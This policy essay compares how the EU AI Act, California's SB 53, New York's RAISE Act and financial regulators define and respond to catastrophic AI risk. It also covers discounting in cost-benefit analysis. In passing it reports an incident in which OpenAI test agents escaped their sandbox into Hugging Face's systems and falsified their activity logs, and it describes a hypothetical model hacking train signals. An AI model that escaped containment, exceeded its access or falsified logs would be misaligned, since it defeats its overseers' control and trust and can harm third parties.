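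The exemption's purpose also weighs against applying it here. Leaving researchers alone makes sense while their experiments affect nobody outside the laboratory, but an agent had entered Hugging Face's systems. A court might still hold the Commission to the Act's wording, particularly for a model that no customer had used. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

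The exemption can also be too narrow. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish code or models with their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, may become liable under the Act. A university group that shares its work openly could face some legal duties that a company testing a far more capable model in private would not.

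### Whether the term limits regulators

A regulator who wanted more power could find plenty of support for it in these texts. "Society as a whole" can cover almost anything, and signatories of the code agree to interpret the code by its purpose so that it stays "future-proof". The definition is also partly circular, because a model presents systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is one specific to those capabilities. If the term has no clear limits, a court will find it hard to rule that the Commission has exceeded them.

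Most of the limits come from other parts of the Act. The Article 55 duties apply only to what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers of the most advanced models", so regulators cannot use them against an ordinary software firm. The harm must be able to spread, which rules out a single bad answer from a chatbot. Safeguards must be proportionate to the risk, and a company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. Researchers are also trying to make the looser terms measurable. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study in the Commission's research collection, proposes a way to measure how widely a model's effects spread.

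This reply is convincing about which companies the Commission can regulate, but less convincing about when they have to report incidents. The Act counts deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental-rights law as serious incidents. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches but sets no threshold for "serious", such as a number of computers or a sum of money. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The vague wording gave OpenAI room not to report, a problem that legislators in California and New York tried to reduce by setting numerical thresholds for harm.

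## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's legislature first tried to quantify an AI catastrophe in 2024, with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill defined "critical harm" as any of four kinds of disaster that a model caused or materially enabled. The first was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The fourth was any other grave harm of similar severity. The $500 million figure was the only precise threshold, because the bill did not define "mass casualties".

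SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the earlier bill would have required developers to have safeguards against theft and a way to shut the model down completely in place before training a model. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat offence.

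Eight California members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind SB 1047 were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, but his veto message gave different reasons. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a risky setting, and that its standards were not based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He agreed with the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action".

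Newsom's point about settings is reasonable for a harm such as biased hiring, which depends on an employer using the model to choose staff. It is weaker for the harms in SB 1047, because instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous no matter who usually uses the model. His point about size is fair, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only large models.

### The case for transparency

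After the veto, Newsom asked for a better approach from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their working group produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report starts from what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Rules based on thin evidence may prove useless, but if governments wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

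The working group's proposed solution was to write rules that produce evidence. If developers have to publish their safety practices, report accidents and let outsiders test their models, legislators will know more when they consider stricter rules. The group called this "trust but verify", meaning that companies know the most about their own models but someone independent should check their claims.

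Bommasani and colleagues distinguish harms with established evidence, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, from those where evidence is incomplete but growing, such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Experts disagreed about whether these less established harms were months or decades away. The working group argued that policymakers could still act on predictions, since nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. The example shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but predictions about AI are weaker evidence because they don't rest on a theory as well tested as nuclear physics.

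The group also drew on three histories:

- **The internet.** Researchers warned about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5% and 10% of connected machines in a day, but the weaknesses stayed in the network's design as it became a commercial system.
- **Tobacco.** Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while in public they stressed how uncertain the science was.
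- **Oil.** A study for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures in 1968. The industry later played down the danger, although ExxonMobil's researchers had modelled global warming quite accurately.

Bommasani and colleagues say they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives. Tobacco and oil are good evidence for disclosure, because in both cases companies knew things that the public needed to know. But all three are cases where the early warnings were right, so they cannot show how often governments waste effort by acting on early warnings, though this matters less for a disclosure rule than for a ban.

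The working group's reasons mostly concern consumers and the public today. The group warns of "potentially irreversible harms" and adds that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right. It does not describe those risks in that passage.

### What SB 53 covers and requires

Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, around these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law.

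In the findings that open the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as the dangers. The definition of catastrophic risk is more exact. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage to property, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to the harm by one of four routes:

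- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight
- doing something else without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 requires both the casualty threshold and one of the routes to harm, although the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents them as alternatives. A model that evades its developer's control but could not hurt anyone is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the act.

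Legislators also excluded information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a chemistry textbook. This follows the working group's advice to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what older technology already made possible. They exempted lawful federal activity too, so lawful military use of a model would not count however many people it killed. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property.

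The findings refer to benefits for "Californians" and threats to "the public", and the definition does not limit where the victims live. Legislators left extinction and future generations out of the act, though the Assembly committee's analysis quotes the 2023 statement on extinction once to show that experts worry about loss of control.

The act falls under the police power, the general power of American states to protect the health, safety and welfare of their residents, which also covers fire codes, quarantines and speed limits. Unlike the European Union or an American president, California only has to say that a danger threatens the public. The working group described keeping citizens safe as a state's "fundamental obligation". Federal law can still override state law, and courts can strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily.

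SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The working group had cautioned against tests based on a company's size, because a small company can build a powerful model, as China's DeepSeek did. Business groups that opposed the bill quoted this warning. Legislators conceded in the findings that smaller developers might need rules later, but wanted to spare them the burden for now. The state's technology department must advise on the thresholds every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

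SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect their models from theft and manage models they use internally. Developers decide what their frameworks say, but the state can penalise developers that break them. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that also prepares for earthquakes and wildfires. If someone is in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The act also protects employees who report dangers.

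The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. For the smallest company in that group, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed both provisions.

Anthropic supported SB 53 because it feared that competition would otherwise push companies to cut back their safety programmes. The law makes it harder for companies to abandon a promise quietly, but it also gives them a reason to promise little. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence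 Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly says that the act secures only a "disclosure of intentions". Both criticisms are hard to answer because the working group itself had concluded from the tobacco case that transparency alone was not enough.

### One incident inside the definition and one outside

Suppose a freight company lets a frontier model run its timetable without human supervision. To clear the way for a late train, the model breaks into the signalling system and changes a signal. Two trains collide and 51 people are seriously injured. If the risk was foreseeable, this falls just within the definition of catastrophic risk, because an unsupervised cyberattack caused more than 50 casualties in a single incident. With 50 casualties and little damage, it would not meet the definition, but the developer might still have to report it, because a loss of control that injures even one person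 is a critical safety incident.

If an extortionist had directed every step of the same attack, the cyberattack route would not apply, regardless of the number of casualties, because a human was supervising. This gap is odd because SB 53's findings list "malicious uses" as a source of catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have covered some attacks of this kind, since it included attacks on critical infrastructure for which a model gave precise instructions.

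Now suppose that 80 hospitals use a frontier model to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first. The model underrates chest pain in older women, and over a year 300 patients come to serious harm, with no more than five at any one hospital. That is nearly six times as many people as the train crash hurt, but no single incident hurts more than 50, and a mistake in ranking patients is not one of the four routes. SB 53 therefore does not require the developer to assess or report this danger.

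### Harms that build up slowly

Critics can fairly object that many of AI's harms look more like the hospital example than the train crash. The Assembly committee's analysis lists bias, privacy violations and lost jobs among harms that have already occurred, and calls large-scale misuse and loss of control "more speculative". Legislators then wrote a law about the more speculative harms, which on its face is good evidence for the priority claim.

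According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53's drafters based its scope on marginal risk, the danger that frontier models add to what existing tools already make possible. Each route to catastrophe the bill covers involves something that once required an expert. A search engine could help someone find out which pathogens are deadliest, but a frontier model might guide that person through making one. A badly designed hospital program, by contrast, is a problem that older software could also cause, and patients can already sue over it. SB 53 leaves those legal duties in place.

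California has also kept legislating on everyday harms. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), its legislature passed a bill in 2026 to stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers. It was one of many AI bills that year, so SB 53 does not seem to have used up the legislature's attention.

Marginal risk explains which routes to harm the act covers, but not why the harm must come from a single incident. A model that stole $10 million from each of 200 companies would cause $2 billion of damage by a covered route, but the thefts might not count as a single incident. The drafters could have followed SB 1047, which referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks". They may have preferred a single event because it is easier to recognise and report. The act does not define "single incident",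 and it requires courts to read its terms liberally, so a judge might count a coordinated campaign as one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, writing for the privacy association IAPP, reported that the technology industry had also pressed for changes. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

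| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as first passed | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | $500 million | More than $1 billion | $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
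| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. Its findings also follow California's, including the hope that AI will improve wildfire forecasting. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the penalties, but also lowered the casualty threshold.

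New York is stricter than California in several ways. The 72 hours to report an incident start once a developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while California only requires them to describe their approach. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to administer the law. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, and large developers pay its costs. However, the New York text contains no whistleblower protections.

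Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom officials can contact before they build, release or operate a frontier model in New York. This requirement is a little like a licence, except that the office does not have to approve anything. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A later New York State Senate bill to amend the general business law would go further by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk".

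### The first year of SB 53

The Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026 was the first serious test of California's law. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. No one had died or been injured, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

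Snow's conclusion is open to dispute. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out is exempt, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Later in August, outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. A state lawyer could argue that the falsification made the incident reportable even though nobody was hurt.

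Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right, because its reporting rules applied when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested and this clearly raised the risk of critical harm. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law. Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 was "designed to be updated". OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has called for a stronger SB 53.

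It is also hard to tell whether companies are obeying the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Anyone can read the frameworks that companies publish, but incident reports and summaries of internal risk are exempt from California's public records law. The first anonymised report on incidents is due in 2027.

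California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the breach. Alabama's attorney general did too, and subpoenaed OpenAI without a frontier-model law to rely on (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, Alabama Attorney General, 2026). States evidently don't need a statute like SB 53 to investigate an AI company after it causes trouble. SB 53 should mainly help by getting information to the state earlier, which didn't happen in the Hugging Face case. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer also helped write the working group's report, concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

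Legislators have begun to add to the law. By mid-September Newsom had signed legislation on independent audits, Tobey and colleagues report. In early December, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, which would go well beyond transparency.

### Federal challenges

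Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws. That month, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a possible attempt by the Federal Communications Commission to override such laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). Despite this pressure, Illinois had also enacted a frontier-model law by October 2026, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

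The California and New York laws both allow for federal rules. A developer can meet either state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that is at least as strict and that state officials have approved. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it. Congress could therefore replace these laws with something weaker. The working group had given an example of this in its history of tobacco, where weak federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts to protect smokers.

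## Financial stability and economic damage as reasons to act

California and New York measure economic catastrophe by damage to property. Finance ministries and central banks worry instead that a cyberattack could stop a country's employers from paying wages without damaging a single building or computer. In 2026 they cited this danger as a reason to prepare for frontier models. They usually call it a threat to financial stability, the ability of banks, markets and payment systems to keep working through a shock.

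### From a flaw in shared software to a bank run

Banks use much of the same software and rely on a few large cloud companies. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a staff paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), that this makes scale the main danger, rather than new kinds of attack. When a model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the same flaw exists at every bank that runs it.

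Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% chance of going offline in a given week. If they fail independently, the chance that five or more go offline in the same week is about one in 730,000. If all 20 depend on one program, and only a flaw in that program can take them offline, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the second carries a serious risk of leaving customers with no working bank.

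The trouble can then spread to banks that were not attacked. A bank makes its outgoing payments partly with money it expects to receive that day. If that money does not arrive, the bank may have to sell bonds quickly, which lowers their price for everyone else who holds them. Customers who hear about the outage may also move their savings elsewhere. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the combination as a potential "macro-financial shock".

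Frontier models also shorten the time banks have to fix flaws in their software. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, explains why in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). When a supplier releases a security fix, a model can analyse it, identify the flaw it corrects and write an attack in less than a day. A bank may be attacked while it is still testing the fix, but installing the fix untested may crash the bank's own systems. To show how costly an outage can be, the board cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a security company's faulty update, rather than an attack, disabled computers around the world and cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

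The models' abilities have grown quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours to carry out. The board reports that models released in late 2025 completed about a third of the attack on average, and that the best models of spring 2026 completed all of it.

A simulated network is easier to attack than a bank, though. In July, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that the most advanced models still struggled to work reliably and covertly in realistic conditions (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*). He added that they were expensive to run at scale and that only trusted partners could use the strongest versions. He did not expect these limits to last. The European board thinks that defenders will gain more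 than attackers in the long run, but that attackers have a "decisive" advantage until then.

Nobody in this debate has put a probability on a financial crisis caused by a frontier model. The European board describes three hypothetical scenarios, the worst of which is a state's coordinated attack on payment and clearing systems, but says they don't indicate how likely such events are. The financial stability argument still has a firmer basis than most arguments about loss of control, because payment systems have already failed for ordinary reasons. Adrian and colleagues cite a fault in the Bank of England's payment system in 2023 and another in the euro area's in February 2025. Both systems recovered quickly, so the faults are evidence that outages can disturb core markets, but not that a longer outage would cause a crisis.

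### What finance officials said about Mythos

American officials had mostly discussed AI in finance as something for banks to adopt. In December 2025 Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced a set of roundtables for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where the heads of the federal financial regulators meet. The roundtables were meant to find the most valuable uses of AI and ways of "scaling innovation while preserving safety and soundness", according to the U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series*. But the council already regarded cyberattacks as a material risk to stability, according to National Mortgage Professional's *FSOC*, an account of the council's 2025 annual report.

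The tone changed in April 2026. In the week that Anthropic announced Mythos, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) lists Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among the banks represented. Canada's finance ministry and central bank met Canadian bankers that Friday.

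Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. He said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Mythos AI raises banking cyber risk concerns* (2026). Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, was more restrained. He said that officials had "work to do" in comparing Mythos with other dangers such as private credit and the energy crisis, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026).

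On 22 April a group that the Bank of England convenes declared British banks "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). This looks premature, because by July Bailey was telling MPs that firms should not treat frontier AI as a minor extension of the existing threat, and that the Bank was considering whether its standard for recovering from an attack was still adequate.

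Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, said that models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system" in the wrong hands. The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos* adds that she was also making a point about budgets, since governments need room to pay for software repairs. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, were more measured. *A Mythos moment?* (2026) concludes that the models strengthen both attack and defence, but that the costs may favour attackers.

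At the end of August, Bailey wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He told them that cyber risk was the most immediate concern about frontier AI and asked them to support "safe and responsible model release" as a priority (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also wanted firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). By then, models had attacked outside systems during tests at several companies, so officials had to consider attacks that no criminal had ordered.

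### Why the Treasury runs the clearinghouse

The Treasury leads the clearinghouse set up under order 14409, while the government's usual cyber defenders, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have consulting roles. When a congressman asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, why CISA was not leading, Mullin replied that the biggest threats from AI came "through financial gain", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). This reason is weak by itself, because attackers who want money may well target hospitals rather than banks.

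CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* suggests that the choice of the Treasury reflects the importance of protecting finance and Bessent's efforts that spring to bring banks and AI developers together. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) gives the less flattering explanation that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and the Treasury was filling the gap. All of these explanations could be true. The Brennan Center's matters most for water companies and hospitals, because the Treasury understands bank security much better than theirs.

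The order names community banks partly because they had asked for help. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that large banks had an early look at Mythos while small ones did not, and that the small banks' trade association had called for a voluntary clearinghouse. As a group, small banks also matter to financial stability. In the European board's mildest scenario, criminals repeatedly rob smaller institutions until customers move their deposits to larger ones.

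The same reasoning applies to local utilities, since a bank without electricity or telephone lines cannot process payments. The case for including rural hospitals on the list depends on public safety rather than financial stability, because closing one could kill people but would not stop lending.

The clearinghouse opened in July as Gold Eagle. Outsiders report flaws through a platform that the government developed with Carnegie Mellon University, and officials plan to use Mythos and other models to find more, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026). The article cites the case of Log4j, a free logging tool inside many commercial products. Hackers exploited a flaw in the tool in 2021, and CISA and private companies then needed months to find and repair the affected software. A central list of flaws should shorten that search.

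Gold Eagle will do less about a problem that Adrian and colleagues consider central to the case for public action. A bank pays the full cost of its own security, but other banks and their customers bear part of the loss if it fails, so it has an incentive to spend too little. Gold Eagle gives a bank better information without changing that incentive. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent that "only a voluntary regime" would put the banking system at risk. Bessent answered that the order struck a good balance between innovation and safety, and that banks already had the strongest cybersecurity departments. Even if he is right about the large banks, they still depend on suppliers whose security they do not control.

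### Competitiveness, jobs and the AI boom

Officials often cite financial stability and economic competitiveness together, although the two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a new model would help American companies sell software abroad but would also help criminals break into banks. An official worried about stability would delay its release until the banks had fixed their vulnerabilities, while one worried about competitiveness would object that each week of delay helps China.

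Trump postponed Executive Order 14409 in May over worries about competitiveness. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* reports that his adviser David Sacks then secured a 30-day limit on government access and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. CSIS reports that a previous draft had allowed 90 days. Bessent told senators that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse, so he and CSIS may have been describing different drafts.

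The two reasons also appear together in the White House (2026) announcement of Gold Eagle. Bessent spoke of protecting "the integrity of the U.S. financial system", while Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke of "cementing American AI dominance". The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of a roundtable in April discusses AI-enabled attacks, but also says the results will help the government "address barriers to innovation". Participants had asked for clearer, less punitive rules on reporting incidents. Such rules would be more convenient for banks, and might also help stability by making them more willing to report.

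An export control in June also brought national security into conflict with financial stability. The Brennan Center reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, apparently after learning of a loophole in their safeguards. European institutions lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, and the European board warned that access could become a means of political pressure. American banks have some reason to share that concern, because an outage in Frankfurt can delay payments in New York.

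Job losses are also economic damage, but unlike a payment outage, they occur even when the software works as intended. If a bank replaces 5,000 clerks with software, no security test or repair will save their jobs. California's and New York's frontier laws do not cover such losses, however large, because layoffs are not among their four routes to catastrophe. The U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of the stability council's July meeting lists AI's effects on labour and capital markets separately from cybersecurity. Mass unemployment could eventually threaten banks, since people without wages may stop repaying their loans, but the remedy would be retraining or income support rather than a test of the model.

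Another stability risk comes from investment in AI. The FSB's members, meeting in Basel in November, worried that companies had borrowed heavily to pay for AI and might struggle to repay if profits disappointed, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). This could happen even if every model were safe. This risk can also be a reason to oppose safety rules, because an official who fears a market crash may hesitate to delay products that investors are counting on.

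### How much policy the argument has produced

Gold Eagle is the clearest result, since it did not exist before Mythos and was taking in reports of flaws within weeks of the order. It is still a modest result, because it came without new powers or money from Congress. The White House says it uses "existing authorities and resources". According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026), it was unclear how companies would join or how officials would protect sensitive reports. A list of unrepaired flaws would be extremely valuable to a thief. The article also raises the possibility that bank supervisors will come to see taking part as good practice, which would make it hard for banks to refuse.

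In Britain the argument has led to more guidance than rules. In May the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, told companies to prepare for faster attacks, but a footnote says the statement is "not intended to introduce new expectations". Bailey's letter goes further. The Bank plans to give more weight in its stress tests to many firms failing at once, and to consult on new cyber rules. It is also considering whether critical services need a stand-in system that could provide a minimum level of service after an attack. These plans would be expensive for banks, although most were still under consideration when he wrote.

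Britain also has a law that lets regulators supervise the technology companies that finance depends on. In April, MPs criticised the Treasury for not committing to use it on major AI and cloud companies before the end of 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Bailey told them in July that he expected the Treasury to name companies within days.

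Very little of this policy applies to the companies that build frontier models. A central bank can order a bank to keep better backups, but it cannot make Anthropic or OpenAI delay a release. According to The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026), Bailey therefore had to ask G20 governments to do it, and he warned that they lacked systems for managing the deployment of advanced models. The FSB cannot compel them either. It responded by drafting twelve good practices for financial firms, then decided to make AI a priority for 2027.

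The European board also found that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists" and pointed to the AI Act as one way to reach developers. In December 2026, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that authorities were still hearing calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action against large technology companies that fix their software poorly.

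## What cost-benefit analysis supports without counting distant generations

When American officials asked for early access to frontier models, they published no estimate of whether the extra safety justified the delay. Governments' standard method for such questions is cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's costs with the money value of its benefits. Transport and environmental agencies routinely use it to choose life-saving rules. A few researchers have applied it to AI catastrophe while giving no weight to distant generations, and conclude that governments should spend much more on safety than they do.

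### What a small risk of death is worth

Analysts put a dollar value on safety by finding out what people pay for small cuts in their own risk of dying. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. That total is called the value of a statistical life. It is based on small risks, so it doesn't measure what anyone would pay to escape certain death.

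Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, take their figures for the value of a statistical life from the US Department of Transportation. For 2021, the department used a main value of $11.8 million and a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. American agencies infer these values mainly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to rely on surveys.

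If each death is valued at $11.8 million, 50 deaths amount to $590 million and about 85 deaths amount to $1 billion. The two thresholds in California's and New York's laws, more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, are therefore roughly similar in size.

Disasters that kill 50 people justify little regulation by themselves. Suppose a disclosure rule costs developers $25 million a year in total. To pay for itself, it would have to prevent one such disaster about every 24 years, or one that kills 50,000 people every 24,000 years. Most of the economic case for frontier rules therefore depends on disasters that are far above the legal thresholds and that nobody has observed.

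### How discounting shrinks the far future

Analysts count a benefit for less the later it arrives. They do this partly because money could earn a return in the meantime and partly because people prefer to have good things sooner. At a yearly discount rate r, a benefit B that arrives in t years is worth

B / (1 + r)^t

today. A dollar in 100 years is worth about 5 cents now at 3%, and about a tenth of a cent at 7%.

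Those are the two rates that American guidance from 2003 tells agencies to use. In November 2023, Biden's budget office replaced them with a rate of 2%, which fell gradually for effects more than about half a century away. Trump's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) told the office to bring back the 2003 version. The office did so that February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

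In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which accompanies the February 2026 edition of the government's appraisal manual, sets a discount rate of 3.5% after inflation. The rate falls to 3% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Since 2018, HM Treasury has stopped the calculation at 125 years. At these rates, a pound in 100 years is worth about 5 pence today.

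Discounting can make even enormous benefits count for very little over the periods that interest longtermists. At a constant 3% a year, saving a hundred trillion lives a thousand years from now would count as much as saving about 15 lives today.

But this result depends on keeping the value of a life fixed, and richer people pay more for safety. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent study commissioned by the Treasury, suggests that an acceptable default is for the value of health to grow by about 2% a year. If the value of a life grew that fast for a thousand years, the hundred trillion lives would count as nearly six billion today, and the far future would dominate the calculation again. The 125-year limit would still exclude it from a British appraisal.

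The current British rate includes one percentage point for catastrophic risk, on the reasoning that a disaster may wipe out a benefit before anyone enjoys it. Freeman and Groom propose nearly the opposite treatment for projects that protect society from disaster. They recommend 3% for ordinary projects but 1.5% for what they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics, because it pays off when people are poorest and most need help. They do not mention AI safety, but it seems to fit this description. At their lower rates, a pound received in 100 years would be worth 34 pence today. The choice of rate matters much less over ten years, since a pound is then worth 86 pence at 1.5% and 71 pence at 3.5%.

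### A catastrophe that kills five billion people

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they consider three causes: nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They propose a package of measures for the US government, including prototype vaccines, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They put its cost below $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or one in 1,000. The benefits follow in four steps:

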